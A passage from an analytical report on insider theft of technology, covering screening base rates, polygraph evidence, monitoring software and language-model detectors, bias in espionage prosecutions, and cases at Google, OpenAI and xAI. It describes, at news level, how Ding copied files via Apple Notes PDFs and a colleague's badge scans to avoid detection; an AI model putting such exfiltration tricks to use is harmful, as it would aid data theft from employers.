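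The table repeats the calculation for a rarer crime, theft for a foreign state, using the middle estimate of four per million staff a year. It also shows the result of a second check that is as accurate as the first.

| Situation | Chance that a flagged person is guilty |
|---|---|
| One thief in 1,000, one check | 8% |
| One thief in 1,000, two independent checks | 89% |
| One thief in 1,000, second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 14% |
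| Four thieves per million, one check | 0.04% |
| Four thieves per million, two independent checks | 3% |

If a company with 10,000 staff screened for foreign agents with one check, it would flag about 100 innocent people every year and catch a real agent about once every 28 years.

A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first check's, but that is hard to achieve. An engineer who works late to meet a deadline may set off alarms for both unusual downloads and unusual hours. Both alarms have the same innocent cause, so the second adds little evidence of theft. Checking whether any files reached her personal computer would be more useful, because a deadline doesn't explain that.

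The rate f must also cover the same period as p. If software wrongly flags 1% of innocent staff each day, and its mistakes are random, it will flag about 92% of them at least once in 250 working days.

### The polygraph review

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions. The US Department of Energy has used it to screen staff at its laboratories. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence and worked through an example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies.

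The example assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which is the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person. Guessing would score 0.5. If the examiners set the threshold to catch most spies, eight of the ten spies fail the test, but so do 1,598 loyal employees. Only about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. If the examiners require stronger signs of deception to fail someone, only 39 loyal employees fail, but eight of the ten spies pass.

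The stricter version classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but an agency that passed everyone without testing them would classify 99.9% correctly.

Real screening would probably do worse. The median accuracy index in the laboratory data was 0.86, but all 57 studies the review used concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes. A question about a mock theft has a clear answer, whereas screening relies on questions such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, and an honest employee may worry about a careless remark from years ago. Spies can also prepare, as did the two Americans who practised polygraph tests while training in Cuba.

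The Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in screening staff. When doctors screen a whole population with a crude test, they can usually follow it with a better one, but the Council found no such follow-up test for the polygraph. It did accept that polygraphs may deter people from spying and prompt some to confess, since both effects depend on people believing in the test.

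### How monitoring software scores staff

Monitoring software examines records of what staff do on their computers. The simplest kind applies rules written by a security team, such as an alert for any large upload to a personal account. Rules work well against methods the team already knows. To find unfamiliar ones, companies use anomaly detection software, which learns what ordinary activity looks like and gives high scores to whatever departs from it.

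*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name that Google has used since 2018. Whenever an employee opens a document, database table or internal site, the system compares a description of the employee's role, team, meetings and other working relationships with a description of the people who have opened the same item before. A neural network turns each description into a list of numbers, and the distance between the lists is the score. An engineer gets a low score for opening her own team's drawings and a high score for opening chip plans that belong to a team she has no connection with.

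Facade trains by contrasting a year of ordinary activity with artificial pairings of employees and files, so it needs no examples of real theft.

Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when a company logs millions of events a day. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that if a system wrongly flagged 0.1% of ten million daily events, it would produce 10,000 alerts a day. They therefore tested a procedure in which analysts review only the ten people the system ranks highest each day and don't review the same person twice within a week.

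For the test, 15 Google employees volunteered to look for sensitive information outside their normal work, such as plans for unreleased hardware or AI research. At ten reviews a day, the procedure would have found three or four of them, assuming that analysts recognised every volunteer they reviewed.

That is a good result for a company with more than 100,000 staff, but most reviews would still be of innocent people. At the middle base rate, about 120 of 100,000 staff would steal technology in a year. If Facade found the same share of them as it did of the volunteers, 3,650 reviews would find 24 to 32 thieves, fewer than one per 100 reviews.

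The true yield is probably lower, because Facade can't detect someone who takes files related to their own job. Google relies on other defences to catch those thefts. About three-quarters of CERT's entitled independents stole from their own area of work, whereas the volunteers had instructions to look outside theirs. Even so, Facade uncovered several serious incidents that nobody had suspected within weeks of its introduction.

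Some newer detectors write out each employee's day as text and train a language model on the days of staff with no recorded misuse. They then score each new day by how badly the model predicts its text. A day can score high for many reasons besides theft.

Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, found that the score partly reflects who the employee is. The text included the day's activity and profile details, such as calendar and organisational fields and a simulated personality. An insider's day of misuse outscored one of the same insider's normal days 68% of the time when the score counted all of the text, and 85% of the time when it counted only the activity. An employee with an unusual profile could therefore get high scores without doing anything unusual.

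Angdembay also tested explanations that attribute the software's alerts to patterns inside the model that are more active on days of misuse. Removing these patterns made the model worse at predicting behaviour, but no more so on days of misuse than on matched normal days. The model used the patterns, but they were not specific to misuse, so an explanation of this kind shouldn't count as a second check on the alert.

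### Why good scores on simulated staff may not last

Companies seldom release their logs, so most researchers test detectors on CERT's synthetic data set, which is separate from its collection of real cases. The synthetic set consists of invented logins, emails, file activity and web browsing, to which its makers added scripted insiders.

Malicious insiders are far too common in the data set. *Insight-LLM* (2025) reports 70 among 1,000 employees in one version and 99 among 2,000 in another, both covering about 18 months. The middle estimate for technology theft would mean fewer than two thieves among 1,000 staff over the same period. The data set also includes other kinds of insider, but they can't account for much of the difference.

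How useful a detector seems depends heavily on the share of staff who are thieves. If it flags 90% of thieves and 1% of innocent staff, 87% of the people it flags will be guilty when 7% of staff are thieves, but only about 8% will be guilty when one in 1,000 is a thief.

The innocent staff in CERT's simulation are also too predictable. Kantchelian and colleagues explain that the simulation produces ordinary activity by random sampling, while real employees behave in much more varied ways. A detector will therefore tend to give fewer false alarms on the simulated staff than it would in a large company.

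Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chimera*, measured how much better detectors score on an easier data set. They generated new data by simulating 20-person organisations in which language models play the staff, plan their own days and talk to each other. They scored existing detectors by F1, which combines the share of culprits a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct (a perfect score is 1). The average was 0.99 on CERT's data and 0.83 on the new data. Detectors would probably do worse still at a real company, because about a fifth of the log entries in the new data came from attacks, and real attacks are much rarer.

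More recent tests show the same trade-off as the polygraph. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports a method that cut false alarms on CERT's data from about 80 a day to six, with an F1 score of 0.675 for identifying insiders. Another method in the same comparison gave fewer than one false alarm every two days but found almost no insiders. The paper calls CERT's data real and presents the result as evidence that the method works outside a simulation, but the data is itself simulated.

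In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025) used a more realistic proportion of threats, about 1% of log messages. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave fewer false alarms than GPT-4o, but Sonnet 3.7 had written the messages, which may have given it an advantage.

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) compared ten language models on 51 days of simulated company records. Each model first chose which employees to investigate, then gave a verdict on each. All ten caught both culprits in the main test, a disgruntled employee and a malicious one. But during an earlier period when nobody had done anything wrong, the best model flagged one of 48 people (2.1%) and the worst flagged 39 (81.3%).

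The closer look at the second stage greatly reduced false accusations. Even the worst model, which investigated 39 innocent people in the main test, accused only one. But eight of the ten models accused the same innocent man, Chris. The malicious employee had tricked him over the phone and then logged in to his account. The eight models connected the call to the login but still treated the login as evidence against Chris. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2, noticed that the login came from an unfamiliar device while Chris was working normally on his own device.

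Newer models may well avoid that mistake, but a test with 48 innocent employees is too small to show that a model is fit for screening. A model that flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%, and the rate must be below 0.1% for most flags to be correct.

### The MITRE experiment

Simulated thieves behave the way their designers think thieves behave. Deanna Caputo and her colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, asked real people to play the part instead. *Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness* (Caputo, Stephens and colleagues, 2009) describes how they recruited 61 MITRE employees and randomly assigned each to one of two roles.

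Both roles gave the participant money troubles and the same subject to research. The "thieves" had accepted a better-paid job that required them to bring inside information about a sensitive contract. The honest group was researching for a prestigious team at work and could earn a promotion and a raise. Everyone had ten hours over seven days to search the company's internal network and the internet on a monitored laptop, then handed in their findings on a CD.

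The researchers couldn't tell the honest group not to behave like thieves without revealing the purpose of the experiment. They told everyone that the study was testing software against keystroke logging, which let them get consent for the monitoring. The person running the sessions didn't know the hypotheses either. The team excluded a few participants who guessed the hypotheses or didn't complete the task properly.

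The thieves ran more searches than the honest participants, downloaded as many documents as they could find and tended to hand over whole files, with an average of 375 megabytes on the CD. The honest participants averaged 69 megabytes, because they chose what they needed and organised it. The thieves also logged on and off more often and opened stored copies of pages through search engines, which the researchers interpreted as attempts to avoid monitoring. To find detailed information, the thieves went through project sites and colleagues' shared folders rather than searching for it directly.

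Random assignment makes this better evidence than a collection of court cases, because the two groups differed only in their roles. The experiment shows that intent can affect how people search even when they break no access rules, but it doesn't show how well the pattern would work as a screening test. A few very large downloads could account for much of the difference between the averages, and Caputo and colleagues don't report what share of honest participants also collected in bulk.

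The thieves risked nothing, and they used a separate laptop that they used for no other work. They also had to search for their material, whereas an engineer who takes her own project already knows where it is. An honest engineer who backs up a project before a trip may download just as much as a thief.

MITRE later ran a larger experiment, with 150 participants. *Malicious Insiders’ Information Search and Collection Indicators from UAM* reports that the experiment produced statistically significant warning signs, which MITRE considers ready for trials in working security programmes. But MITRE (2024) also lists anomaly detection among the methods that did not help detect insider risk.

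That seems to contradict Google's experience with Facade. One possible reason is that Facade looks for people who open files unrelated to their work, which its volunteers were told to do. A thief who already has a reason to open the files may look ordinary.

### Screening by nationality

Nationality is easy to screen for but is a very weak test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one country accounts for half of the people who steal technology for foreign states and 10% of honest staff. At the middle base rate of four thieves per million staff, about 20 in a million staff from that country would be thieves. An employer who investigated all of them would investigate 50,000 people for each thief and still miss half of the thieves.

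Selective investigation can also make the test look better than it is. If investigators examine one group twice as closely as another, they will find more thieves in it even if both groups steal at the same rate, and the results will seem to justify the extra attention.

Critics say that US prosecutors have singled out people of Chinese descent. Kim found that they made up 16% of defendants charged under the Economic Espionage Act from 1996 to 2008 and a majority of those charged since 2009. Of the defendants with Asian names, 26% were never convicted or were convicted only of false statements or similar offences arising from the investigation, compared with 11% of those with Western names. Convicted defendants of Asian descent received an average sentence of 23 months, about twice the average for those with Western names, and judges denied bail to defendants of Asian descent about five times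 as often.

Kim describes the 26% as possibly falsely accused, but that figure is an upper limit on the share who were, as is the dismissal rate for all defendants. He inferred ethnicity from names and couldn't adjust the sentences for the value of what each person stole. Mulvenon, in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, criticises the method and data of Kim's earlier study and argues that the key variable is nationality, not ethnicity.

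Fang and Li tried to separate prejudice from a real difference in how often people steal. If prosecutors are prejudiced against Chinese suspects, they will charge them on weaker evidence, and more of those cases will fail. Of the closed cases against defendants with Chinese names, 30.3% ended in dismissal or acquittal, compared with 18.1% of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide about 2% of the time.

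Fang and Li's results also bear on Mulvenon's argument. Chinese American defendants faced more trade-secret charges per person than other defendants who were US citizens, but courts convicted them on a similar number. Fang and Li conclude that ethnicity, not citizenship, explains the difference in charging.

The test has two weaknesses. Cases with evidence and witnesses in China may be harder to prove, so more of them could fail even if prosecutors were fair. The closed cases also leave out 33 fugitives, 24 of whom had Chinese names. If courts had convicted all 33, the failure rates would have been 24% and 17%, and chance could easily explain the difference.

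People who stay abroad after being charged are not always guilty. Ellen Chen Yeh, a former Texas Instruments employee whom prosecutors charged in 2008, stayed in China until 2013. When she stood trial, a jury acquitted her on every count. I think the evidence points towards some prejudice, but it doesn't establish how much.

These figures omit Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist whose blueprints turned out not to show the device that prosecutors had named. Screening needs an accurate second check, which investigation is supposed to provide. In Xi's case, investigation failed at first because no one who could read the blueprints looked at them until after he had been criminally charged.

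The government replies that it pursues China because China is behind many of the thefts. In 2020 the Justice Department said that about 80% of its economic-espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60% of its trade-secret cases had some connection to China. "Some connection" is a loose standard. In Fang and Li's data, China was the alleged beneficiary in 36% of cases under the Act. China's share of prosecutions also depends partly on where investigators look.

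Matthew Olsen, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, ended the China Initiative in February 2022 after a review. Skadden's *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative* (2022) reports that he called it "not the right approach" and replaced it with a strategy aimed at hostile states in general. Axios' *DOJ ends China Initiative after racial profiling accusations* (2022) reports that he also defended the department's actions as "driven by genuine national security concerns".

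Many of the charges against academics concerned undisclosed ties to Chinese institutions, and prosecutors had dropped several of these cases in the previous year. The Justice Department set a higher bar for prosecuting professors, according to PBS's *U.S. drops name of Trump's China Initiative after criticism*. Rowe's study in the *William & Mary Law Review* found that almost all the professors it covered were convicted of some crime, but that prosecutors had charged none of them with economic espionage. Convictions for failing to disclose a grant are weak evidence that screening academics finds spies.

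The dispute has since revived. In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, said that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0" (Samson, 2026, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). He added that most of the investigations had not led to charges. Outsiders can't easily check his claim, because an investigation that ends without charges may leave no public record. For the same reason, Kim's figures and Fang and Li's omit innocent people whom investigators cleared without charging them.

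Fear of spies can also lead to much broader exclusions. A Cato Institute study (2021) weighed the costs of espionage by foreign-born people against the costs of keeping them out. It concluded that the danger did not justify banning travel and immigration from China, but did justify continuing to exclude potential spies under existing law.

### Choosing where to look first

A test that is wrong about 92% of the people it flags can still save a lot of work. If the company with ten thieves examined 109 staff at random, it would probably find no thieves, but it would find nine if it examined the 109 people the test flagged.

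Whether screening is worthwhile depends on what happens to the 100 honest employees it flags. If an analyst spends a few minutes checking records the company already keeps, they lose little. If the company suspends everyone flagged, it punishes 100 honest people to stop nine thieves. The National Research Council recommended that agencies, if they use polygraphs at all, treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate and never as grounds for action against an employee. Shaw and Sellers recommend similarly limited use of their critical-path model.

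Employers can also reduce false alarms by screening a group in which theft is more common. Suppose that a fifth of staff leave each year and that eight of the ten thieves are among them. Four in 1,000 leavers would then be thieves. About 27% of the leavers flagged by the same test would be thieves, compared with 8% of those flagged when all staff are screened. Screening people who resign is also fairer than screening by nationality, because resignation coincides with an opportunity to steal and the same check applies to everyone who leaves.

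After an alert, analysts should look for evidence of the theft itself, such as company files in a personal account or a message offering them to a competitor. More evidence of unusual behaviour won't help much if it has the same innocent explanation as the first alert. Analysts should also check whether someone else could have used the employee's account, and someone who understands the technology should check what the files contain.

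## Proven and alleged thefts at AI companies

In the best-documented theft from a frontier AI company, an engineer named Linwei Ding copied details of the supercomputers Google uses to train its models. A jury heard the evidence at an 11-day trial, and the judge spent much of the next seven months reconsidering it. The other public cases rest mainly on what prosecutors or companies allege.

### What Linwei Ding copied

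Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job gave him access to confidential documents about the chips, the machines that hold them and the programs that coordinate thousands of chips. Some of the chips were Tensor Processing Units, which Google designs itself. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia.

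On 21 May 2022 Ding began moving this material to a personal Google Cloud account. He pasted it from internal documents into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google logged certain transfers out of its network, but prosecutors say this method helped him avoid immediate detection. The uploads continued until 2 May 2023, according to the indictment, or until about April 2023, according to the Justice Department's summary of the trial evidence.

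Published figures for the size of the theft measure different things. The government counted 1,255 documents totaling an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors claimed that only 105 of the documents, about 8%, contained trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) mentions more than 14,000 files, which is probably the page count mislabeled.

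### His work for companies in China

Ding was looking for a job in China by May 2022, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In June, about three weeks after his first upload, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese AI company, sent him emails showing that it had offered to make him its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. He was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023, where he helped Rongshu look for investors. He never told Google about the company.

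By the end of May 2023 he had founded a company, Zhisuan, which planned to sell software for managing AI supercomputers. He took it through MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, and gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of the company in return for investment. On 24 November he presented Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing. Five days later he circulated a company document that mentioned experience with Google's platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He also told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could do so.

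### How Google found out

Google discovered the theft in two stages, beginning on 2 December 2023, when its monitoring detected Ding uploading more files, this time from China and to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had destroyed every copy of Google's non-public information in his possession, but he didn't mention the earlier uploads.

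The statement was false. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing. By the time he resigned, he had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

Google learned about the Beijing presentation around 29 December. It cut off Ding's access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his network history, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China. The colleague, a former intern of Ding's, said Ding had asked for this.

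Google discovered the theft about 19 months after Ding's first upload. Its monitoring produced the first warning, but according to the indictment, Google found the main theft only after it learned of the start-up. Most of the copying had ended almost eight months before Ding resigned, so a review of just his last month would have found only the December uploads. Google could reconstruct the earlier copying because it had kept the older records.

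The badge trick should have been risky, because Google had an alarm for employees whose badge was scanned in one place while their account logged in from another. If Ding was online from China on the days his colleague scanned the badge, he should have set it off. The indictment describes the alarm but doesn't mention that it went off in his case.

### Whether the documents were secret

Ding's lawyers argued that he might have been a bad employee but had not stolen any trade secrets. Their main points concerned the legal definition:

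- Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect the information. More than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and the confidentiality labels made little sense. One document marked "Confidential" was a picture of a cartoon.
- Much of the technology was already public in Google's patents.
- The information had little value by itself, because Google's advantage came from spending billions of dollars on equipment. One lawyer compared the documents to a single piece of a complex puzzle.

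They also described the copies as personal notes to help him remember his work, according to The Wire China. This is a version of the argument about what engineers may take with them in their heads. It would have been much stronger if Ding had relied on his memory instead of copying more than a thousand documents, hiding how he did it and lying about having them.

The defence's best point was probably the number of people with access. But the indictment alleged that Google restricted the secrets to employees who needed them for their jobs, guarded its buildings and trained its staff in confidentiality. Such measures only have to be reasonable, and a large company can't build a supercomputer if only a handful of people know how it works.

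In January 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, one of theft of trade secrets and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of documents. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected Ding's request for an acquittal or a new trial on the thefts, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports.

### Why the espionage convictions failed

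The government had considerable evidence that Ding wanted to work with the Chinese state. He applied to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that his product would help China reach an international level of computing power. An internal Zhisuan memo from December 2023 listed government agencies among the company's intended customers. At trial, prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled entities, one with an AI supercomputer and the other with custom chips.

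The timing of the evidence was a problem because the thief must have the foreign government's benefit in mind when committing the theft. Ding finished the main uploads in spring 2023, but most of the evidence of his plans for state entities came from that autumn. Chhabria said at a hearing that it was "very hard" to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October.

Prosecutors replied that Ding could have had the plan as early as May 2022. They also pointed to December 2023, when he downloaded the files to his own computer and his interest in state customers was clear. Chhabria thought the prosecutors had never presented that download to the jury as a theft, so they couldn't rely on it afterwards.

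On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He called it a "rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence on one element (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*). He also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

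Prosecutors failed to prove that Ding took the files in order to help the Chinese government, though he may still have been interested in helping it. Many insiders take files just in case, which suggests that people often decide what to do with stolen material after they have it. Prosecutors will therefore often have trouble proving what a person intended at the time of the theft.

It is also a problem for anyone counting cases. The FBI described the January verdict as the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. A researcher listing cases in February would have recorded Ding's conduct as a theft for a foreign state, but by September the same conduct would have been recorded as an ordinary theft of trade secrets.

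### The sentence and the sanctions

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) reports $25,000.

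Ding had asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. In his sentencing memorandum, summarised by MLex (2026), he argued that Google had lost nothing and cited the judge's finding that he never used the documents to build a product. Prosecutors had told the jury that the files would let him skip much of the work of designing a supercomputer. Both claims can be true, because the documents could have saved a capable company years of work but been of little use to a start-up that never got going.

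Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected to him, under a 2023 law on significant thefts of American trade secrets. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, two of its investment funds and a company that one of the funds owns. The sanctions were a government decision, and the jury at Ding's trial did not decide whether MiraclePlus, which was not a defendant, knew that he had stolen anything.

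### The recording device at OpenAI

Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, of secretly recording conversations at the company. He is awaiting trial, and nobody has proved a motive.

Alfozan is a 35-year-old Saudi national who became a permanent US resident in 2020. He worked at Meta and a start-up before OpenAI hired him in July 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026). He worked on OpenAI's product team.

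The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint. Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government.

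Prosecutors give several reasons for suspecting Alfozan:

- Cameras recorded him near the room on several dates before the discovery, although he had no permission to enter it or join meetings there.
- He had allegedly used a workplace software tool to ask repeatedly about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars.
- A chatbot account associated with his wife contained questions about installing and hiding a recorder.
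- On 5 October, after OpenAI had found the device, he allegedly entered the room and appeared to look behind the television.
- The same day, he allegedly left a bag in another room. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identity card and a similar recorder.

The last two allegations, if proven, would strongly link Alfozan to the device. The camera footage from before the discovery is weaker evidence, because many employees walk past a conference room. According to Lacsina in *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room*, OpenAI reported the device to the FBI and dismissed Alfozan. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October.

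The only charge is using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors can prove it without showing that he recorded a trade secret or that anyone else was going to receive the recordings. A conviction on this charge would not appear in a count of Economic Espionage Act convictions.

### The alleged Saudi connection

Prosecutors have said much more about Saudi Arabia in their bail arguments than in the charge. They allege that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried several times to recruit him for an AI project there. *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (CBS News, 2026) reports their claim that a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets that Alfozan's wife and infant son used to leave the country in October. The FBI also says that Alfozan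 had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia, according to *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026).

None of this establishes that he was working for the Saudi government. A job offer from a wealthy person with an AI project is ordinary for an OpenAI engineer, though it could also be a government recruiter's first approach. In a court filing quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), prosecutors suggest that he may have wanted to improve his own business prospects, to help a foreign government, or both.

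His lawyers replied that he usually buys one-way tickets because his meetings change at short notice. They counted 138 airline bookings in his email since January 2021, and 96 of them (70%) were one-way. If he normally books this way, a one-way ticket is at most about 1.4 times as likely if he was fleeing as if he wasn't, so it is very weak evidence that he was fleeing. But the 70% covers all his flights, and he may book work trips differently from trips to Saudi Arabia with his family. It also has no bearing on who paid for his wife's ticket.

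His lawyers presented 46 letters of support and offered to have him wear an ankle monitor and surrender his passport. On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse nevertheless ordered him held as a flight risk.

On 24 November Tse changed his mind and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which draws on CNBC's coverage. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that their investigation was not finished. They said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many of them about "what may be trade secrets".

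These statements don't necessarily conflict. Recording a secret is not enough for a charge of trade-secret theft, which also requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner. Prosecutors may have had the recordings for some time without learning more about their purpose.

OpenAI found the device after about two days. But if the recordings date from throughout September, most must have come from another device or from an earlier use of this one, and the recording went unnoticed for up to four weeks. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

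### Moves between rival AI companies

Unlike Ding and Alfozan, some employees are accused of helping another American AI company. Those disputes usually lead to civil suits, and the best known involve xAI, which Elon Musk founded to compete with OpenAI.

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped develop its Grok models. Its complaint alleged that he sold about $7 million of xAI stock, accepted a job at OpenAI and copied confidential files to a personal system in July. He then allegedly renamed files and deleted records to hide the copying. xAI said that it discovered this in August during a routine review of its security logs, and that Li admitted at a meeting to taking files.

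In September Judge Rita Lin barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI had confirmed that its material was deleted. The order was provisional and did not decide whether he had stolen a trade secret. For Li, it had much the same effect as a non-compete agreement, which California would not have enforced, but xAI first had to present evidence of copying.

xAI sued OpenAI itself later that month. It alleged that OpenAI was hiring its staff to obtain its secrets, and gave three main examples: Li, a second engineer who had allegedly sent source code to his own devices, and a finance executive who knew how xAI ran its data centres. OpenAI replied that it had no interest in other companies' trade secrets and that the suit was part of a campaign of harassment by Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI and later fell out with it.

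Lin dismissed xAI's complaint in February 2026 because it contained too few allegations about OpenAI's own conduct, as opposed to that of the departing employees. She allowed xAI to file a revised version. The dismissal is not evidence that Li took nothing, since an engineer can take files hoping to impress a new employer that never asked for them and never sees them. But a wave of resignations, even with some copying, was not enough to show that OpenAI was behind it.

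Other cases involve AI companies but are less informative about theft of AI research. Apple's suit over former employees who joined OpenAI concerns Apple's own secrets, and Apple is better known for its devices. Scale AI, which supplies training data, sued its competitor Mercor and a former employee in September 2025 over more than 100 documents about customers. Mercor said that the man had old files in a personal Google Drive and that the company had never opened them. In February 2026, prosecutors charged three engineers from Iran with taking chip secrets, not AI models, from Google and other companies.

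### Model weights

No prosecutor or company seems to have publicly accused an employee of a frontier AI company of stealing model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run a model. Ding's files described how to build and operate the machines that train models. He would still have needed chips, money and a team of engineers to use that information.

The known leaks of model weights came from people outside the companies who had permission to use the models. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA models with approved researchers, and someone posted them online within about a week. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an older model.

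Business partners count as insiders, so the Mistral leak is a case of an insider releasing weights without permission. But the leaker made the model available to everyone, and is not known to have been paid, gained a new job or had a foreign buyer. Most research on insider theft concerns people who expect to gain something, so it is of little use for understanding people who release a model because they want others to have it.

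The lack of a public case against an employee is only weak evidence that no employee has taken model weights. A company that recovered a stolen copy would have good reasons to say nothing, since a lawsuit would alert investors, customers and foreign governments to the gap in its security.

### How the cases compare

The table covers the cases with enough public detail to compare. Everything about Alfozan and Li is an allegation.

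| Person | Role | Taken or sought | Alleged beneficiary | Apparent motive | First signal | Time to discovery | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Google software engineer | Documents on AI chips and supercomputers | Himself and his start-up in China | Career and business gain | Alert about an upload, then news of his investor pitch | About 19 months | Convicted of seven thefts, acquitted of espionage, appealing |
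| Abdulrahman Alfozan (accused) | OpenAI product engineer | Executives' conversations | Not established | Not established | Staff found a recorder | About two days for the device, up to four weeks for the recordings | Awaiting trial, on bond |
| Xuechen Li (accused) | xAI engineer | Confidential files on AI models | Himself and, xAI claims, OpenAI | New job | Review of security logs | About two to three weeks | Temporary order in September 2025; suit against OpenAI dismissed in February 2026 with leave to amend |
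| Employee of a Mistral customer | Business partner's staff | Weights of an older model | The public | Not known | The model appeared online | Days after it appeared | No known charge |

Li's alleged conduct closely fits CERT's "entitled independent" pattern. He allegedly copied files shortly before leaving, and his employer found the copying by checking its records. Ding fits the "ambitious leader" pattern better, because he planned a company, deceived his employer and kept taking material for a year. But he was allowed to see the material he took, and there is little public evidence that he recruited colleagues to steal.

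Alfozan's case is harder to classify. If the allegations are true, he wanted information that his job didn't give him, which is more typical of an ambitious leader or a spy. The early approach from a well-connected Saudi resembles the recruitment of Twitter's staff, but prosecutors have not publicly alleged that anyone paid him or asked him to record anything. The alleged method also differs from those in CERT's data on stolen files, since a recorder in a television doesn't show up in the company's download logs.

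None of these three accounts includes a grievance against the employer, which is consistent with the larger collections of cases. But three cases are very little evidence. If half of all thieves at AI companies had a grievance, there would be about a one in eight chance that none of these three did.

The cases are also unusual in ways that made them public. Ding pitched his company at a conference, and the government has a particular interest in AI and China. xAI and OpenAI had been in a bitter public dispute before Li changed jobs. An engineer who took a few files from one AI company to another, used them carefully and kept quiet would not appear in the table.

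## What the evidence implies for frontier AI staff

There are too few public cases to calculate a theft rate for AI companies. A rough estimate has to start from the rate among technology workers in general, then adjust for how AI staff differ.

### The chance of a theft in a year

Suppose a company has N staff, and each has the same chance r of stealing technology in a given year. The company should expect Nr thefts a year. If staff act independently, the chance of no theft is e^(−Nr), so the chance of at least one is:

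1 − e^(−Nr)

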